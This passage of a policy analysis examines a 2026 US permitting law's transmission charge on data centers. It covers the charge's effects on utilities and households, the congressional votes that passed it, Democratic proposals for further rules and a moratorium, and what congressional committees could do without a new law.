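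The utility could issue taxable bonds instead, but an interest rate one percentage point higher would cost about $11 million more in the first year. The American Public Power Association wants the Treasury Department to allow contracts of up to 20 years, which it says would not require a change in the law. In the earlier example, a 20-year contract with an 85% minimum cut the loss to $1,103 million. Allowing longer contracts looks like one of the cheapest protections available, and Democrats could press for it without waiting for a bill.

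The association is less helpful to Democrats on federal pricing rules. It signed the White House pledge in July, but it opposes even the Ratepayer Protection Act's requirement to consider a standard, arguing in its April letter that this would duplicate or slow local work. That concern is fair for a small town's utility with few staff, but less convincing for a large city's utility, which can hold a hearing without much trouble.

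### Consumer groups and unions

Consumer and environmental groups disagree more about what Congress should give the industry in return for data centers paying than about whether they should pay. In NYPIRG's *Oppose the Permitting Reform Data Center Power Grab* (2026), 185 organizations urged congressional leaders in October to reject BAAJA, objecting mainly that faster permits would bring more data centers, pipelines and gas plants. Food & Water Watch, which supports a moratorium, had dismissed the Ratepayer Protection Act in June because it wanted a comprehensive framework that began by stopping new projects. Consumer Reports viewed that bill more favorably.

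Labor unions praised BAAJA's passage, according to Blum, who didn't name any. Building-trades unions have an interest in the construction work that faster permits would bring. The National Electrical Contractors Association, which represents 4,500 unionized contractors, told the House in April that it supported the effort to meet growing demand while protecting ratepayers. Construction workers would lose a lot from a moratorium but little from a charge that leaves projects profitable, so Democrats who favor a moratorium may be opposed by a traditional ally.

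### Whether higher charges push data centers off the grid

An anonymous technology official told Harder that BAAJA's provisions were an "unprecedented level of discriminatory treatment" and could lead some developers to build their own off-grid power systems. The warning is plausible, though the official had an interest in making the charge sound self-defeating.

The 500 MW data center with expensive lines would need 700 MW of generators to run without the grid. At $2 million per megawatt, paid off over 15 years at 7%, they would cost about $154 million a year. On the grid, the data center would pay the network charge plus about $56 million for capacity. This comparison leaves out maintenance and assumes that fuel would cost about as much as buying power from the market.

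| Pricing rule | Network charge | Total with capacity | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | $52 million | $108 million | Grid, by $46 million |
| Higher of average and incremental | $90 million | $146 million | Grid, by $8 million |
| Combined for transmission, average for distribution | $100 million | $156 million | Own plant, by $2 million |
| Combined for the whole network | $138 million | $194 million | Own plant, by $40 million |

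The third row shows roughly what a large customer would pay under BAAJA in a state that kept average pricing for distribution. The comparison in that row is close to a tie, so different fuel prices or generator costs could easily reverse the result.

If the data center goes off the grid, other customers lose less than the warning suggests. The utility never builds the expensive lines, so other customers lose only the savings the higher charge would have brought. If the lines cost $20 million, staying on the grid is still $30 million cheaper for the data center than leaving, even with combined pricing for the whole network. The charge is therefore least likely to drive away the data centers whose arrival helps households most. An existing data center that disconnects is more worrying, because the utility has already built its lines.

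Developers were also turning to their own generators before Congress proposed the charge. The 185 groups cite an estimate that gas generation being developed specifically for data centers grew from about 4,000 MW in early 2024 to more than 189,000 MW. Utilities will own some of those plants, and many may never be built, but the growth began when transmission pricing was more favorable to data centers. Speed is the more likely cause, since a developer with its own generators doesn't have to wait years for a grid connection.

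Some politicians promote off-grid power as a way to protect households. Representative Nick Begich of Alaska, who introduced a House bill to make off-grid power systems easier to build, said they would let industry grow without forcing households to subsidize it, according to Must Read Alaska's *Begich Introduces Companion Bill to Meet Data Center Energy Demands*. He has a point where new lines are expensive, but off-grid plants still compete with other buyers for gas and turbines.

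If Congress wanted to keep data centers on the grid, it could charge them the higher of average and incremental cost. In the example, grid power would then cost the data center $8 million less than a private plant. Households would give up the $48 million a year they would gain under combined pricing, but they would gain it only if the data center stayed on the grid.

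## The chances of enactment after the December 2026 permitting vote

BAAJA's transmission charge became law because a minority of Democrats accepted faster permitting in return for it and other concessions. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including Schumer, and two Republicans voted against it, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). The House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent in favor, according to Geman's *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump* (2026). About a third of Senate Democrats and a fifth of House Democrats supported the bill.

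### What each side gave up

Democratic senators Heinrich and Whitehouse negotiated the deal with Republican senators Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia and Mike Lee of Utah. The text they released on 30 September covered 12 topics, from mining to historic preservation, according to *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from IFP, a think tank that favors faster permitting.

Republicans and business groups mainly wanted quicker approvals. BAAJA tightens the deadlines for reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that makes federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it. Projects with little federal involvement no longer need a review. Opponents generally have 150 days to sue over an approval, down from up to six years in many cases.

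Democratic supporters got protection for permits that agencies have already issued. Wind and solar developers badly wanted this because the Trump administration had been holding up their projects. The law also expands federal power to approve large transmission lines and oversee utilities' planning. *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* (St. John, 2026) reported that even environmental groups that fought the bill considered its transmission reforms vital to US climate goals. The data-center charge was a third concession, and the easiest to explain to voters angry about their electricity bills.

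Most Democrats thought the bill conceded too much. Representative Jared Huffman of California, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called it "the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history," according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries of New York, the House Democratic leader, said some of the changes to environmental review went "way too far." Other lawmakers said tribal nations feared that agencies would approve projects without properly consulting them. The AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, and the main renewable-energy groups supported the bill, while the League of Conservation Voters and the NAACP opposed it.

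The two sides also disagreed about timing. Oregon's Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, delayed the Senate vote while they sought amendments, including a ban on data centers on public land. They were among several Democrats who wanted to wait for the next Congress, when their party would have a stronger position. Republican leaders wanted to move quickly because any bill unfinished by January would have to start again under Democratic control.

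Waiting would have let Democrats write the text, but they would still have needed Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Republicans accepted a binding charge on data centers in a package that gave them most of what they wanted on permitting. It's hard to see why they would have accepted it for less. Taking the deal was probably right as a way to protect ratepayers, but that doesn't answer Huffman's objection to what the party gave up for it.

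### Signed, but not yet in force for data centers

Trump signed BAAJA on 3 December (Portuondo, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, 2026). The White House promoted it as a way to lower costs and create jobs (*President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Portuondo expects Trump and the bill's Democratic supporters to argue over which projects benefit, because Senator Whitehouse wanted more renewable energy and Trump has not been keen to support it.

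No data center is paying the new charge yet, and coverage of the signing gave no date for the first payments. Trump's signature began the rulemaking period for FERC and other agencies, and Geman expects a new round of lobbying over what data centers pay for grid services. McCarthy (2026) writes in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?* that the main question for FERC is how to prioritize all the new work.

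FERC proposed its last major rule on transmission planning in April 2022, finished it in May 2024, and then gave grid operators and utilities most of a year to file compliance plans. At that pace, data centers would start paying in about 2030. FERC should move faster this time because BAAJA sets deadlines for the transmission rules, but payments before late 2027 look unlikely.

The delay makes further legislation harder to pass. Republicans can argue that Congress should see how the charge works before adding to it, and Democrats will have no results to cite in response for most of the next Congress.

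### What Democrats still want

Because BAAJA's firm requirements cover only transmission, the bills planned for 2027 will probably focus on other costs, such as power plants and local wires. Dingell introduced her permit bill, which covers both, in the same week as the House vote on BAAJA.

Representative Paul Tonko of New York leads the House version of Van Hollen's bill. He said in June that Congress would be making a mistake if it did no more than pass the Ratepayer Protection Act, Portuondo reported.

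Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants FERC to make data centers pay for local transmission upgrades that the grid wouldn't otherwise need. BAAJA may already do much of this. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) also described incentives for data centers to bring new generation and batteries, reduce their power use when asked, run on clean energy and pay local prevailing wages. These incentives would give data centers a reason to limit their effect on power prices, which a transmission charge can't do.

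Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts takes a broader approach. His office's *protecting communities from data center impacts discussion draft* would have officials assess a proposed site's effects on water, noise, wildlife and jobs, as well as on energy costs for homes and businesses across the same regional electricity market. The regional scope is sensible, since a data center in Virginia can raise the capacity price in New Jersey. But the draft is still rough, and leaves blank the distance from the site within which officials would measure noise and light.

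E&E News reported that House Democrats have also promised bills on data-center pollution and water use. Communities care about both issues, which may be better reasons to oppose a particular data center than its effect on electricity rates. But adding pollution and water provisions to a bill about electricity costs would probably lose the support of Republicans who might accept the cost provisions alone.

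Democrats also have less to trade than they did in October, because the industry now has permitting reform, which was what it most wanted from Congress. They may still have a smaller concession to offer, the exemption for communications facilities from BAAJA's charge in S. 5848. If the House doesn't pass that bill before the current Congress ends in early January, companies that want the exemption will have to ask Democrats for it. Democrats could then narrow the wording or demand a charge for generation in return.

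### The dispute over a moratorium

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez want to stop construction of new AI data centers until Congress enacts national safeguards. Pallone became the idea's most powerful supporter in June, when he unexpectedly called for a nationwide moratorium while a House subcommittee was considering the Ratepayer Protection Act. He called that bill and the others before the subcommittee "not nearly enough," according to E&E News' *Data center energy bill hits speed bump*.

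By late July Pallone had softened his position. He told Siegel (2026), in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*, that he would first pursue "federal guardrails," meaning pollution rules, standards for where data centers can go, and ratepayer protections. If Congress couldn't agree on those, he might turn to a moratorium. He said half a dozen towns in his New Jersey district had recently imposed moratoriums or rejected major projects, and that most states had no rules of their own.

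Pallone compared his plan with New York's. In July, under Governor Kathy Hochul, New York became the first state to pause new data-center permits while officials worked on policies. Pallone said that he and New York were "kind of both saying the same thing," but whether the pause or the rules come first matters a lot to the companies. Developers who have to stop construction first want the rules finished quickly so they can build. If Congress writes the rules first, they can keep building while it argues, so delay suits them unless they believe the moratorium is coming.

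There is little reason to expect Congress to enact a moratorium on new data centers. Schumer told union leaders on 14 July that Senate Democrats wanted data centers to pay their fair share but had "not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" Castor, who sits on Pallone's committee, said she understood his position but didn't think Congress could "just stop everything now." Jeffries said a moratorium was not a position he had taken, and Heinrich opposes one. Even if Democratic leaders changed their minds, Trump would almost certainly veto a moratorium bill.

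A federal moratorium has almost no chance of becoming law before 2029. Pallone's threat could still have some effect, because companies face real bans from towns and states and might accept federal rules that made voters less hostile. If they did, it would be mainly because of those bans.

### The votes a bill would need

The table uses the early election count and assumes that it holds, that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

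| | House | Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic seats | 220 | 53 |
| Votes to pass an ordinary bill | 218 | 60 to end debate, then a majority |
| Republicans needed | 0 | 7 |
| Votes to override a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Republicans needed | 70 | 14 |

Democratic leaders in the House can lose only two Democratic votes before they need Republican help, and 46 House Democrats have just voted for a bill to speed up construction. Some of them are leaving Congress, but a few who stay could defeat any bill they thought would stop data centers from being built.

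#### A bill that Trump signs

Hawley, who wrote the GRID Act with Blumenthal, is the most likely of the seven Republican votes needed in the Senate. The other six are harder to identify. Senators Rick Scott of Florida and Roger Marshall of Kansas introduced a resolution on the Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March, according to a copy of the Congressional Record on congress.wiki (2026). Such a resolution has no legal force, so sponsoring one is weak evidence that a senator would vote for a mandate.

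Most Republicans who have worked on the issue accept that data centers should pay. *Husted leads bill to protect Americans from footing the bill* (Office of Sen. Jon Husted, 2026) argued for building AI infrastructure "without passing the costs on to working families and small businesses." Many Democrats would gladly endorse that. But Husted's bill was voluntary, he has lost his seat, and his fellow Ohio Republican Bernie Moreno blocked Heinrich's mandatory version in September.

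Trump's position could help Democrats. He wrote in January that he never wanted Americans to pay higher electricity bills because of data centers, and that technology companies had to pay their own way. His pledge asks companies to pay for new generation as well as power lines. He has also now signed a law with a mandatory charge, so he would find it awkward to veto another on principle. Representative Gabe Evans of Colorado, the Ratepayer Protection Act's lead Republican in the House, said that bill "codifies President Trump's ratepayer protection pledge," according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*. Democrats could make the same claim about a binding version with more justification.

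However, the administration strongly supports AI construction. Siegel judged in July that aggressive regulation was unlikely to become law even under a divided government, and BAAJA's passage doesn't change that outlook much, because Republicans got so much in exchange. The proposal most likely to pass is probably a narrow bill that makes utilities charge data centers for the new power plants and local wires they need, perhaps with some disclosure rules.

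Even a binding bill like that might not change much in states that already have strong tariffs. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm cited in Howland (2026), *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, thought the voluntary bill would "largely reinforce" states' existing move toward large-load tariffs. That limited effect could help a mandatory bill pass, since companies in those states would have little to lose. Resistance would come mainly from states that use low power prices to attract data centers.

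Democrats could get around the Senate's 60-vote requirement with a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority. That procedure is for taxes and federal spending, so it would suit a tax on data centers with the proceeds going to household bills. Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the federal budget is merely incidental, so a rule about what a utility charges its customers would not fit. Trump could still veto a reconciliation bill.

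#### A rider on a bill that has to pass

Democrats could instead attach a provision to a bill that Congress can't easily drop, such as a government funding bill or the annual defense authorization. Trump would then have to accept the provision or veto the whole bill, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that a president can't strike out individual parts.

Funding bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, so a rider works best for something that Republicans dislike only mildly. That might include collecting better data on data centers' electricity costs, or letting city-owned utilities sign 20-year contracts without losing the tax exemption on their bonds, if the Treasury Department won't allow this on its own. Merkley and Wyden could also use a funding bill to bar the Interior Department from spending money to approve data centers on public land. Such a ban normally lasts only as long as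 the funding, usually a year.

A full national pricing rule would be much harder to fit into a funding bill. The next regular deadline for those bills is 1 October 2027, and Democrats would have to decide whether data-center charges were worth risking a government shutdown.

#### A veto override

The Ratepayer Protection Act won 417 votes in the House, far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but members often vote differently after a president of their own party objects. A bill to help finish a water pipeline in Colorado passed both chambers without opposition, but Trump vetoed it in December 2025. The House failed to override the veto the following month because most Republicans sided with him.

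Congress has overridden a Trump veto once, in January 2021, on the annual defense bill. Members of both parties badly wanted that bill, which Congress had passed every year for six decades. A standalone data-center bill has far less support. Overriding a veto would take 14 Republican senators, and Democrats would struggle to find even the seven they need for an ordinary vote. A data-center provision would probably survive a veto only as part of a bill with support as broad as the defense bill's.

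### What committees can do without a law

From January, Democrats will chair the committees in both chambers, which gives them powers that Trump can't veto. The most useful is the power to subpoena documents and testimony. Pallone's staff spent four months this year meeting Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Anthropic and other companies to ask about their energy use, environmental effects and commitments to local communities. They couldn't force anyone to answer because Democrats were in the minority, but Pallone could compel answers as chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

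The most useful documents are the contracts between data centers and utilities, and the utilities' studies of the cost of serving each data center. Both are often confidential. A committee that obtained twenty contracts could compare their discounts, minimum payments and exit fees, which outside researchers mostly can't do.

A company could refuse a House demand for documents. If the House held it in contempt, the Justice Department, run by Trump's appointees, would decide whether to prosecute. The House could also sue, but the case might not be resolved before that Congress ends. Large technology companies would probably hand over some documents anyway to avoid a public fight about electricity bills.

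Committees can also press FERC on how it writes BAAJA's rules, including who legally owes the transmission charge and how much of a shared line counts as a data center's cost. Members can question commissioners in public and file comments while FERC is drafting the rules, but they have to be more careful with contested cases, such as Maryland's complaint about PJM. In 1966 a federal appeals court threw out an agency's decision because senators had questioned its chairman too closely about a pending case.

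The Senate also has power over FERC because it confirms the commissioners. FERC has five seats, and one term ends each June. If Heinrich chairs the Energy Committee, he could refuse to advance a nominee who wouldn't commit to a strong rule on data-center charges. But FERC needs at least three commissioners to act, and in 2017 vacancies left it unable to issue major orders for six months. If Democrats blocked too many nominees, they could delay the charge that Heinrich negotiated.
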